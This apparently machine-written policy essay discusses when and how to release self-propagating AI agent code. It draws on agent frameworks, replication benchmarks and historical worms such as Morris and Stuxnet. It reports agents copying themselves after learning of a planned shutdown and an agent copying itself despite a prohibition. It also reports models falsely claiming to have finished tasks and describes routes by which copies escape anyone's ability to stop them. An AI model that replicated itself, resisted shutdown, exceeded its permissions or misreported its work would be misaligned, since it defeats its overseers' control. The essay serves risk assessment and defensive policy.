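# Norms for Publicly Releasing Self-Propagating Agent Code

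## What self-propagating agent code is and who decides on its release

Self-propagating agent code is software that lets an AI agent start working copies of itself without a person starting each one. Some developers offer products in which agents keep running and multiply, and some security researchers build AI-driven worms inside isolated networks to test whether they work. Whoever writes such code must decide whether to publish it and how much of it to show. Publishing is hard to reverse because strangers can copy a public repository before its author changes their mind.

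### Worms, agents and frameworks

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person acting at each step. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year, according to figures collected in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Worms of that generation carry a fixed set of attacks, which their makers choose in advance. Patching the flaws those attacks exploit stops the worms on machines whose owners install the patches. The fix for the flaw behind both outbreaks had been available for months, but many owners had not installed it.

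An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A chatbot asked how to free up disk space gives advice, while an agent with command-line access can delete the files, check the result and carry on. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) uses much the same definition and names two parties behind any agent. The owner sets it up and can change or revoke its permissions, and the provider supplies the language model. Self-propagating agents fit this description poorly, because a copy that no person set up may exist without anyone knowing about it or being ready to switch it off.

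An agent framework is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a schedule. The best-known one is OpenClaw, a free and open-source project that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Users choose a model, and OpenClaw connects it to their messaging apps, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. By default, the scheduler gives the agent a turn every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. It can also run particular tasks at set times, so the agent can keep acting even when nobody has sent it a message.

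The OpenClaw project grew very fast. Less than three months after the first commit, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars measure interest rather than deployment, however. Lin (2026) conceded in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a September 2026 announcement on the project's own blog, that deployment of persistent agents was still limited and that IT departments in most organisations banned such platforms by default.

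A schedule does not make an agent independent either. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues kept several OpenClaw agents running around the clock on virtual machines and found that they rarely used the scheduler unless their owners directed them to. The agents mostly asked for instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The study covered two models and an early version of OpenClaw, which has since had a major new release, so it is weak evidence of what an agent would do today. It does show that a framework can let agents act unattended well before they make much use of that ability.

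An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A proprietary model runs on computers that its provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can do either.

### Copying the weights and copying the identity files

"An AI copying itself" can describe two quite different events, and much of the confusion about the danger comes from running them together.

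In the first, the agent copies the weights of the model it runs on. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, which needs more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second. If the model is proprietary, the agent would first have to steal the weights from a company that guards them. It would then need one or more machines with enough specialised hardware to run them. Open weights don't have to be stolen, and small models need less hardware. The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto, for example, carried an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU).

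In the second, the agent copies only the files that define it. An OpenClaw agent keeps its persona, operating instructions, notes on tools, user profile and long-term memory in ordinary text files. The framework includes the configuration files in the model's context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. A typical agent's defining files total about 50 KB, compared with the terabyte above, and upload in a fraction of a second. The only other thing the copy needs is the framework, which is free to download.

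Copying identity files takes much less skill than copying a model, because the agent doesn't have to steal weights or find a rack of processors. It has to obtain a server, install the framework, move a few text files across and start the program. System administrators do this every day, and current models can do it too.

The copied files do nothing by themselves, however. The new agent needs a model to call, a machine to run on and usually some way of paying for both. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter, reported that an OpenClaw agent had set up a second agent on a rented server, paid for through a Bitcoin payment network, and then bought it access to a model from its own cryptocurrency wallet. The company that sold the access called this the first documented case of an agent buying credits from it autonomously. The company's statement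 confirms the purchase but doesn't establish how much the owner had arranged beforehand. If the owner funded the wallet and suggested the project, the agent did much less on its own.

Each of these needs gives someone a chance to intervene. The hosting company can shut down the server, the provider can refuse the requests, and a payment firm can block the card. These controls are incomplete because some hosts have free tiers, cryptocurrency is harder to block than a card, and an agent whose provider cuts it off can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. An agent that copies its identity files and calls an open-weight model on an unmonitored machine has escaped the provider's control without stealing any weights. Which outside parties could still stop a running copy therefore matters more to a release decision than which kind of copying the code performs.

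The dispute over Anthropic's October 2026 research turned on the same point. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. In one experiment they ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports critics' objections that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the experiments did not show self-replication. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold,’* (Wright, 2026) also noted that security in the experiments was lax and that Anthropic had not built a fully autonomous system. The objection about the controlling model seems the most important. If the model directing the spread runs on one machine, whoever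 controls that machine can stop the spread, and the TV boxes are then closer to a network of remotely operated devices than to a population of independent copies.

Text can also spread between agents without any new agent starting. Guan and colleagues describe earlier work by Cohen and colleagues on a self-replicating prompt, a piece of text that gets an AI email assistant to forward that same text to other assistants. The prompt takes over agents that other people already run. Publishing such a prompt means publishing the working part of the attack, even though it looks like ordinary prose, so it belongs in the discussion of release.

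### What "release" can mean

The least an author can release is a written account explaining that the attack is possible, roughly how often it worked and what defenders might watch for. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of weaknesses in deployed agent frameworks, releases little more than this. It reports aggregate results, leaves the affected frameworks unnamed and withholds the exploit details until fixes are available or an agreed date arrives. An author can go further and publish the test network without the worm, as Guan and colleagues plan to, so that others can test defences on it. With vetted access, the author goes further still and gives the code itself to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

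Publishing code goes further than any of these, and public releases vary more than the phrase "open source" suggests. A repository may hold a fragment that an expert would need weeks to turn into anything, or a finished program with an installer, documentation and a permissive licence. OpenClaw is released in the second form, under an MIT licence that lets anyone change the software and pass it on. The amount of work left for the reader is probably a better guide to the effect of a release than the wording of the licence, because people who intend harm ignore licences.

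Describing an agent is also harder to separate from releasing it than with older software, because an agent's instructions are largely written in plain language. A paper that printed a self-propagating agent's instruction files in an appendix would have released part of a working system, whatever its authors called it.

### Who publishes

Developers publish to offer a product. In February 2026, for example, the company Conway Research launched Automaton, an agent meant to earn money and run for as long as it can cover its own costs (The Innermost Loop, *Welcome to February 18, 2026*, 2026). Researchers publish to show a danger, as the Toronto group did in June 2026 when it described its worm but withheld the code. Criminals publish to spread a tool. In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put the source code of its Shai-Hulud worm on GitHub with instructions for use. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP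 Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code* also reported that the group was promoting a contest with cash rewards for attacks that used the worm.

The publisher's purpose is a good guide to how the publisher will behave, but it doesn't reliably indicate what the code can do in other hands. A researcher's proof of concept, meaning working code written to show that an attack is possible, becomes malware when someone else runs it against a stranger's network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this risk by listing damage by malicious users among the possible effects of their own paper.

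Purpose affects which norms people will follow. Researchers can take credit for a finding without releasing the program, so they lose fairly little by withholding it. Developers who withhold the program have no product, so they are more likely to accept limits on what the code does by default. One such limit is authorised copying, which means copying only onto machines whose owners have agreed to run the copy. Criminals will not follow any publication norm, but their releases still affect everyone else's decisions because they change what attackers already have.

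### Who decides

The developer who writes the code is the first to decide whether to release it, and often decides alone. A programmer with a GitHub account can publish a self-propagating agent in an afternoon without asking anyone. A company's legal or security team may review the code first, but ethics boards and referees don't normally review a developer's release.

Academic authors have more people to consult. Guan and colleagues sought guidance from several offices at their university, told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and followed their field's ethics standards, citing the call for papers of USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. They also report that this kind of research required designing new institutional processes. A university whose review procedures cover human subjects and hazardous materials may have no one responsible for judging whether a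 worm's source code should be released.

Journals and conferences can refuse a paper or ask for changes, but a preprint may already be public by then. The Toronto paper, for example, appeared as a preprint while it was still under peer review. Referees in such cases can shape the final version but can do nothing about the details already made public. If a research community wants its referees to have a say in release, it must involve them before the preprint is posted.

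The makers of affected software can't veto a release, but they can influence its timing. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* went to the maintainers of the affected frameworks before publication, and further details are being withheld until the maintainers issue fixes or an agreed deadline passes.

Code hosts such as GitHub are usually the last to decide, after the code has been uploaded. They can remove a repository, but this does not remove copies people have already made elsewhere. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, dates the discovery of the Shai-Hulud repositories to 12 May 2026. By the time GitHub took them down, there were already forks, which are independent copies that survive when the original disappears. A host can make the code harder to find, but only someone who has not yet published it can be sure of keeping it private.

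### The questions a decision must answer

Anyone who makes or reviews a release decision has seven questions to work through. They come in this order because an early answer can settle the decision or narrow the questions that follow.

1. Which properties of the code call for special care? An agent that runs on a schedule is a different case from one that starts copies of itself on other people's machines.
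2. Can the author keep the code contained, both during testing and after others have it?
3. If the code is meant to help, for instance by patching the machines it reaches, does that purpose justify letting it spread by itself?
4. What does publication add to what attackers and defenders could already do?
5. Whom should the author tell before publishing, and how long should they have to respond?
6. How much should the author publish: a description, a partial release, access for vetted applicants, or everything?
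7. What do code hosts, service providers and the law allow?

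## Which properties of the code call for special care

Ordinary software routinely copies itself, and a self-propagating agent calls for special care to the extent that it departs from the usual arrangement. A shop's website, for example, may run on three servers on a quiet morning and thirty during a sale, with a program called an autoscaler starting and stopping the extra copies without human approval. The shop rents the machines, pays the bill, sets the maximum number of copies and can shut them all down, and every copy runs the same code.

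### Five properties to check

The most important property is whether the owner of each machine has agreed to run the copy. An autoscaler starts copies only inside an account its operator opened for that purpose. Code that copies itself onto strangers' machines needs the greatest care whatever its other properties, because every new copy is an intrusion. The agreement must cover the copying itself. Someone who gives an agent a cloud password so that it can maintain a website has not agreed to host ten more agents.

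A written instruction is weak protection against unwanted copying. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a job like an autoscaler's, which is to add copies of a program when demand rises. Each agent ran on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running many copies of a program, and demand overloaded the agent's own service. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service every time and never made more copies than the task required, 20 in all. Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial. In a variant, the agents were forbidden to use cluster resources, which conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial. This is not plain disobedience, because the instructions conflicted, but it does suggest that an author who wants to restrict copying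 should withhold the access that further copies would need rather than rely on an instruction to the agent.

The next property is who pays for the code to run. The operator of a runaway autoscaler will notice the problem when the bill arrives, if not sooner. The owners of infected machines pay for a worm without knowing it, and Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each further infection by their Toronto worm at zero. An agent that earns its own money falls between the two. Its customers may pay willingly, but no single person's budget limits how long it runs or how many copies it makes.

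A reviewer should then ask whether one party can stop every copy. The shop can do this by closing its cloud account. If copies run on several hosts, under separate accounts and with separate funds, each host can stop only the copies it runs. The answer should specify who can stop the copies and how, since "someone could switch it off" often means several companies would each have to notice and act.

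Code that can edit itself calls for special care because its edits can make a review out of date. An autoscaler's copies are all identical, so one review covers them all. If an agent can rewrite its own code or instructions, a reviewer can vouch only for the version they read. An edit can also change the other properties, for example by removing a spending limit or adding a new host.

Code that runs a local open-weight model calls for special care because no provider can cut off its access, as one could with a hosted model.

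### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton* is a useful example because its README, the introductory file in a code repository, describes all five properties. Automaton has the same MIT licence as OpenClaw. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news and data site.

When it first runs, the program asks a person for a name, an opening instruction and the creator's address, and generates a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent. The agent then works in a continuous loop, with command-line access to a Linux machine. While it has enough money, it uses a leading model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, slows its schedule and drops non-essential tasks. Close to zero, it keeps model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. At zero, it stops.

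This rule works as a spending limit, since an agent that earns nothing eventually shuts down. It also puts the most pressure on the agent to make money when it has the fewest honest options left. A person can bypass the limit entirely by adding money to the wallet.

The agent can rewrite its own source code, install tools, change its schedule and add new skills while it is running. Conway Research describes several checks: protected files that the agent cannot modify, limits on the rate of change, a log of every edit, and a right for the creator to audit all edits. The log is stored on the machine where the agent has command-line access, so a reviewer should check whether the agent could alter it.

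A successful agent reproduces by renting a new virtual machine, putting money in a new wallet, writing an opening instruction and starting the child. The child inherits three written rules against causing harm, but it has its own identity and funds, so stopping the parent doesn't stop the child. The software records which agent created which, and parent and child can exchange messages. The README lists three commands for the human creator, which show the agent's status, display its logs and add funds, but none for stopping a whole line of descendants.

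Automaton as shipped is closer to an autoscaler than its publicity suggests. Its agents run on Conway Cloud, a service that exists to host them, so the copying is authorised. They use hosted models, and the README lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 among others. Conway Research could probably stop every agent on its own servers. But the MIT licence lets anyone change the code to use another host and a local model, and Conway Research would have no control over those copies. Since easy changes can make this much difference, a reviewer should classify a project twice, once as it ships and once as it would be after the easiest changes.

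The design also describes more than anyone has observed. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes an interview from two days after the announcement, in which Wen said that thousands of agents were already running and checking GitHub for updates. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards, which makes him the agents' best-documented source of funds. He was vague about which agents made money, explaining that an agent with a profitable strategy had no reason to advertise it. Requests to GitHub are evidence that programs are running, but they do not establish that the programs support themselves or have created child agents.

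### The dispute between Wen and Buterin

Wen argued that models are already intelligent enough to do useful work but are held back by lack of access, since a person must still sign in or approve a payment at almost every step. He conceded that self-funding agents could go wrong, for instance by wasting their users' money. But he argued that people should build them in the open, where a community can watch how they develop, because otherwise they will develop in secret.

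Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied on 19 February 2026 that this was wrong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his objection to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. He thought that, for now, a greater distance would lead agents to produce "slop" instead of solving people's problems. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he argued, a greater distance would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that the longer an AI acts without human correction, the further it can go in pursuit of the wrong objective.

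Wen's argument is stronger for the code than for the running agents. Anyone can read Automaton's source, find a flaw and propose a fix, and the README invites them to. But each agent can edit its own copy, so the running code gradually diverges from the public repository. Automaton registers its agents on a public blockchain, which lets outsiders find them and follow some of their payments. But outsiders would most want to know how the agents get their money, which Wen said successful agents would keep secret. Openness is a reason to publish the design, but that doesn't require giving thousands of copies a wallet each. Developers could study the same code on a closed network with play money.

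Buterin's objection needs to be more precise before anyone can apply it. An autoscaler starts servers without anyone approving each one, but the long feedback distance does no harm because people have set the goal and the maximum number of servers in advance. Distance becomes a problem when the goal is open-ended and the code can change. For a release decision, the practical questions are how long a person would take to notice that a copy was doing something unwanted, and how long it would then take to stop it. Automaton's creator can read the first agent's log every evening. Conway Research does not explain whether that person also has audit rights over a grandchild, which gets its opening instruction from another agent.

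Buterin's complaint about slop is a claim about usefulness. Earnings from willing customers would be some evidence against it, but Wen offered no figures. EtherWorld notes that agents described as sovereign still mostly depend on centralised model providers, which weakens the rhetoric on both sides. While they do, a provider can cut them off, although it may not know that it should. Buterin identified the property that deserves attention, but his warning about irreversible harm applies mainly to stronger models and to versions that no longer need a provider.

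### Spore.fun

An attempt at this before Automaton was Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024 as an experiment in artificial evolution. Two outside researchers followed it for four months (Hu and Rong, 2025, *Spore in the Wild*). They collected 17,214 social-media posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

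Each Spore.fun agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and promotes it on the social network X. Money from the token pays for the agent's computing. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce by copying its settings, with random changes, into one or more children. If the token does not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent is supposed to destroy itself. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program, though the owner can still switch the machine off.

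The project's slogan was that only AI may create AI, and people were meant to be spectators. Reproduction worked as designed. The second generation had two agents, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The spectators turned out to be essential, however. Automated traders bought up each new token as soon as it appeared and left the new agent without funds, so the developers twice rewrote the launch procedure to protect later generations. The developers could also end any agent with a kill switch. X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts. Success was measured by a token's price, which also depended on people because it reflected a craze among speculators at least as much as anything the agent did. Hu and Rong therefore describe the agents' sovereignty as provisional.

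Spore.fun gives Wen's argument some support. Its public transactions let two outside researchers reconstruct births and deaths that they could not have seen in a private experiment. It also shows that the claim "no human required" can mean little in practice. The table compares both projects with the autoscaler and the Toronto worm.

| Property | Autoscaler | Automaton as shipped | Spore.fun | Toronto worm |
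|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine owners' agreement | Yes | Yes, on Conway Cloud | Yes, on rented machines | No |
| Who pays | The operator | The creator at first, then the agent's wallet | Buyers of the agent's token | Owners of infected machines |
| One party able to stop all copies | The operator | Probably Conway Research, on its own servers | The developers | Nobody, outside the laboratory |
| Changes between copies | None | Agents can rewrite their code | Random changes to settings | New attack plan for each target |
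| Model | None | Hosted | On a rented cluster | Local, open-weight |

The worm is the only one of the four that copies itself without permission, and the only one that no single party could stop in the wild. Automaton and Spore.fun are a concern because a few changes would leave no one in charge of either.

### The same code with a stronger model

None of these properties measures whether the code works. That depends largely on the model, and the model can improve while the code stays the same.

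Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University demonstrated this in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* by testing 32 locally run models in the same agent framework. They told each agent to replicate itself in a new container, a lightweight virtual machine, and gave it the credentials to request one. The agent had to transfer its own code and weights, identify and install any missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. A trial succeeded if the copy ran independently and answered a greeting.

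With the same framework and instruction, the agent produced a working copy at least once in ten trials with 11 of the 32 models, and never with the other 21. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded seven times, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Success rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.69), and no model scoring below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of language models, succeeded.

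The phrase "no human intervention" in the title applies only to the steps between the instruction and the result. People supplied the goal, the credentials and the hardware. Both containers were on one server belonging to the researchers, and nobody tried to stop the agent. The main experiment therefore measured whether a model can install a copy of itself on a machine it is allowed to use. The paper also describes cases in which agents copied themselves without an explicit instruction after learning of a planned shutdown. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, credits the group's 2024 and 2025 studies with documenting chain replication, in which copies make further copies. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be outside the experiments.

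The numbers are also rough, since seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The group mostly left out proprietary models, reasoning that a copy would still depend on the company's server. That follows from the group's definition of a separate copy, but it excludes agents that copy only their identity files and keep calling a hosted model, as Automaton's children do.

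*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), breaks replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running while avoiding human control. Its 20 families of tasks include signing up for a cloud account, getting past an identity check with a forged document, and creating a copy that can itself create another. The tests run in a sealed environment that simulates many outside services.

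AISI first tested seven frontier models, the most capable of their time. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine families. The models handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well, but failed the identity check completely and had trouble setting up copies that would last.

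AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the latest published scores, which cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The best models were still weakest at installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions at that point.

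RepliBench gives better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that fails at a necessary step probably can't replicate by any route that needs that step. A model that passes every step separately may still fail to combine them, and AISI doesn't claim that it would succeed. Failure is informative only if the model tried the task, and AISI saw models report finishing tasks they had not attempted, or refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated. The relevant steps also depend on the code under review. A poor score on stealing weights, for example, is irrelevant to an agent that copies only its identity files. The tests also date from summer 2025, before any of the models named in Automaton's README came out.

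Zhang and colleagues object that the success rates in both the Fudan studies and RepliBench measure ability, not risk. In their own load-balancing trials, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves every time, but only Qwen made too many copies. This distinction is important to a company choosing a model to run its servers. It matters less for deciding whether to publish code, because a stranger who downloads the code can tell the model to replicate. For that decision, a model's ability to replicate when told to is close to the right thing to measure.

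More recent experiments suggest that the answer can change quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test in which Anthropic placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not carry out the full sequence. Critics noted the test's lax security, and the software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread. The lax security is a good reason to doubt that the worm would do as well on real devices, but neither objection explains why some models did better than others, since all had the same help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study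 by Palisade Research, likewise found much higher success rates for frontier models than for open-weight ones against the same targets.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's own account of the work, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Performance can also improve without a new model. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

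A classification should therefore carry a date and name the models tested with the code. A later reviewer can check and overturn "Does not replicate with any open-weight model under 30 billion parameters, October 2026", while "does not replicate" is likely to become false without anyone noticing. Authors who keep their code private can repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears and change their minds about releasing it. They can't undo publication, so before they publish they need to judge the code by the models that people will probably be running a year or two later.

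## Whether the author can keep it contained

An author who keeps self-propagating code private, to retest it when stronger models appear, still has to run it somewhere. People have been running such tests for more than forty years, and even careful researchers have lost control of a program overnight. An author who claims the code is contained has to explain what keeps it off other people's machines, who can stop the copies if that fails, and whether their method would still work if the program malfunctioned. If the author then publishes the code, a reviewer also needs to know which of these protections exist only in the laboratory.

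### The Xerox PARC worm

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. At the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and stood idle for much of the night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that ran on these idle machines. Each worm was made up of segments, copies of one program that ran on different machines and exchanged status messages. When a segment stopped sending messages, the others found an idle machine and started a replacement. These worms showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, ran an alarm clock that telephoned people, and tested the network connections of up to 120 machines at once.

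The copying was authorised, and the machines themselves enforced the permission. A segment could check whether an Alto was idle and request that it restart from the network, but nothing on the network could force a restart. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, so a worm could not damage a disk left in a machine.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night to test its control mechanism. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new copy failed as it started and the worm went on looking for another machine. They could not tell which machines were still running copies, and some of those that might have been were behind locked doors.

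Shoch and Hupp stopped the worm with an emergency command sent over the network, which told every segment to halt whatever else it was doing. They had built in the command, and written a separate program to send it, out of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". All worm activity stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. The command could reach every segment because they were all on networks at the researchers' own site. Its success also took some luck, because the corruption, if they were right about it, had damaged the part of the program that started new segments and spared the part that listened for the command.

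A worm could also outgrow its limit without any corruption. Suppose a worm is meant to have two segments, one at each end of a cable, and someone unplugs the device that joins the cable's two halves. Each segment loses contact with the other, treats it as dead, and starts a replacement. When the halves are reconnected, the worm has four segments instead of two, even though every segment followed its rule correctly based on the wrong information it had. An agent told to keep three copies of itself running could make the same mistake whenever a network fault hid one copy from the others.

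Shoch and Hupp responded by making the segments exchange more information and by writing a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network. The watcher kept a log and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew past a set size. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

The simplest PARC worm had a self-destruct timer that ended each segment after a random interval. The researchers added it to make segments die more often, so that they could test how well the worm replaced them. The timer was not meant as a safeguard, and it put no limit on how long the worm as a whole could run.

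An older way to deal with stray copies was to send another program after them. Shoch and Hupp mention Creeper, a program that moved around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, and in a later version copied itself. A second program, Reaper, moved through the same network, finding copies of Creeper and logging them out. Anyone who uses this method has two travelling programs to contain, a problem that recurred with Welchia and other worms meant to help.

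### Fred Cohen's experiments and the ban on them

A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to other programs and runs when somebody runs them. Fred Cohen, then a student at the University of Southern California, wrote one in November 1983 for a seminar on computer security. He wanted to test it on a computer that the whole department used. His professor, Leonard Adleman, recalled that the chairman agreed, saying "Sure, why not?" (WeLiveSecurity, 2017).

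*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes precautions that were good for the time. Cohen reports that he carried out every infection by hand, so the program could not spread without him. It did no damage, left traces that would reveal any unplanned spread, and stayed in encrypted pieces that nobody else could easily use. Afterwards he cleaned the infected files. Nothing escaped, although the machine was in everyday use. The administrators had consented on behalf of the users, most of whom did not know about the test.

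The administrators were alarmed because the attack worked so well. Cohen gained full control of the system in under an hour in all five trials, and once in under five minutes. Even people who knew about the experiment ran infected programs. The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the machine, including planned work on tracing viruses and strengthening passwords. Cohen prepared prototypes for other kinds of system and spent several months negotiating for permission to test them. He offered to let security staff oversee everything, but the security officer refused to read the proposals, and the administrators refused to release sanitised logs for offline study.

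Cohen argued that such bans block only legitimate work, because trustworthy users will not launch attacks anyway and malicious users will ignore the ban. This is a strong objection to withholding the logs, since nobody could have infected a machine by reading them. It is a weaker argument for more trials on a shared computer, because trustworthy people can cause accidents, as Shoch and Hupp did when they crashed 100 machines despite having permission and good intentions.

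A later experiment addressed the reasonable part of the administrators' worry. In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks' use of a Univac 1108, a large computer that ran a well-known security model. Nobody else used the machine during the tests, and it had one system disk, one terminal, one printer and accounts created for the purpose. After 26 hours of use, he demonstrated a working virus to about ten people, including administrators and security officers. Because the machine was separate, he could show the danger without putting anyone outside the experiment at risk.

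### How the Morris worm's limit failed

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, had no such arrangement when he released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. He intended the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention.

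To do that, it had to avoid accumulating copies on the same machine. When the worm reached a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there and, if so, was supposed not to add another. But Morris worried that defenders would keep the worm out by programming their machines to falsely answer yes, so he made it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He expected few extra copies, partly because a copy died when its machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

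Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If a vulnerable machine had reported an existing infection 225 times, the one-in-seven rule would have given it about 32 extra copies that night, and its next shutdown was perhaps a week away. Spafford describes this rule slightly differently, as one copy in seven that never looked for others, and considers it the likely main cause of the overloading.

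*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis done at MIT from the captured program, describes other faults in the check. Copies that arrived within seconds of each other could fail to detect one another. A copy selected to quit kept running until it had finished a good deal more work. On a slow machine the check could time out, and then both copies carried on. These faults reinforced one another, since extra copies slowed the machine, a slow machine made the check less reliable, and a machine with several copies probably sent out more infections. The limit therefore worked least well on machines that already had many copies. On one machine at the University of Utah, the queue of programs waiting to run rose to about 100 within an hour of infection. Fewer than ten was normal for that kind of machine in quiet hours.

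Morris's check was only partly a safeguard. It would have reduced the load on infected machines, but it also helped the worm stay hidden, and he deliberately weakened it so defenders could not use it. If outsiders can trigger a limit, they can use it to stop the program, so an author who wants the program to survive has a reason to remove the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask what a limit was for as well as whether it exists.

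The worm also had no emergency stop command. When Morris saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and eventually they sent an anonymous message telling programmers how to kill it. According to Spafford's chronology, the message went to a mailing list at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, about ten hours after the first signs of the worm. Networks and computers were so overloaded that it did not get through for well over 24 hours. Some sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, which Eichin and Rochlis found delayed critical messages by as much as twenty hours. By 5 a.m. on 3 November, a group at Berkeley had already published its own first steps for halting the spread.

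The warning failed because it had to travel over the same network that the worm was clogging, and because it could work only if thousands of strangers read it and acted. Morris also had no working way to count the copies. The worm contained code to signal a machine at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything. Spafford could not tell whether Morris intended this code for monitoring or to throw suspicion on Berkeley. At its height, the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10% of the internet, according to Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

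### Limits inside worms that were already loose

Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry were attacks, so their makers were not thinking about a duty to contain them. They are still useful evidence because each had a built-in limit, and because *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) attributes all three to states, which had more skill and money than most people who publish code.

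#### Stuxnet's target checks and expiry date

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that Stuxnet was written to sabotage a particular industrial control system, or a set of similar ones, by reprogramming the controllers that run the machinery. Trend Micro notes that the code looked for specific hardware configurations and sabotaged only those. This check limited the damage much more than it limited the spread. Symantec, the security company where Falliere and colleagues worked, traced about 12,000 infections back to attacks on only five organisations. *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites* (McCaney, 2011) reports that all five were in Iran and that the worm spread far beyond its initial targets. Bystanders' machinery kept working, but they still had to remove the worm from their computers.

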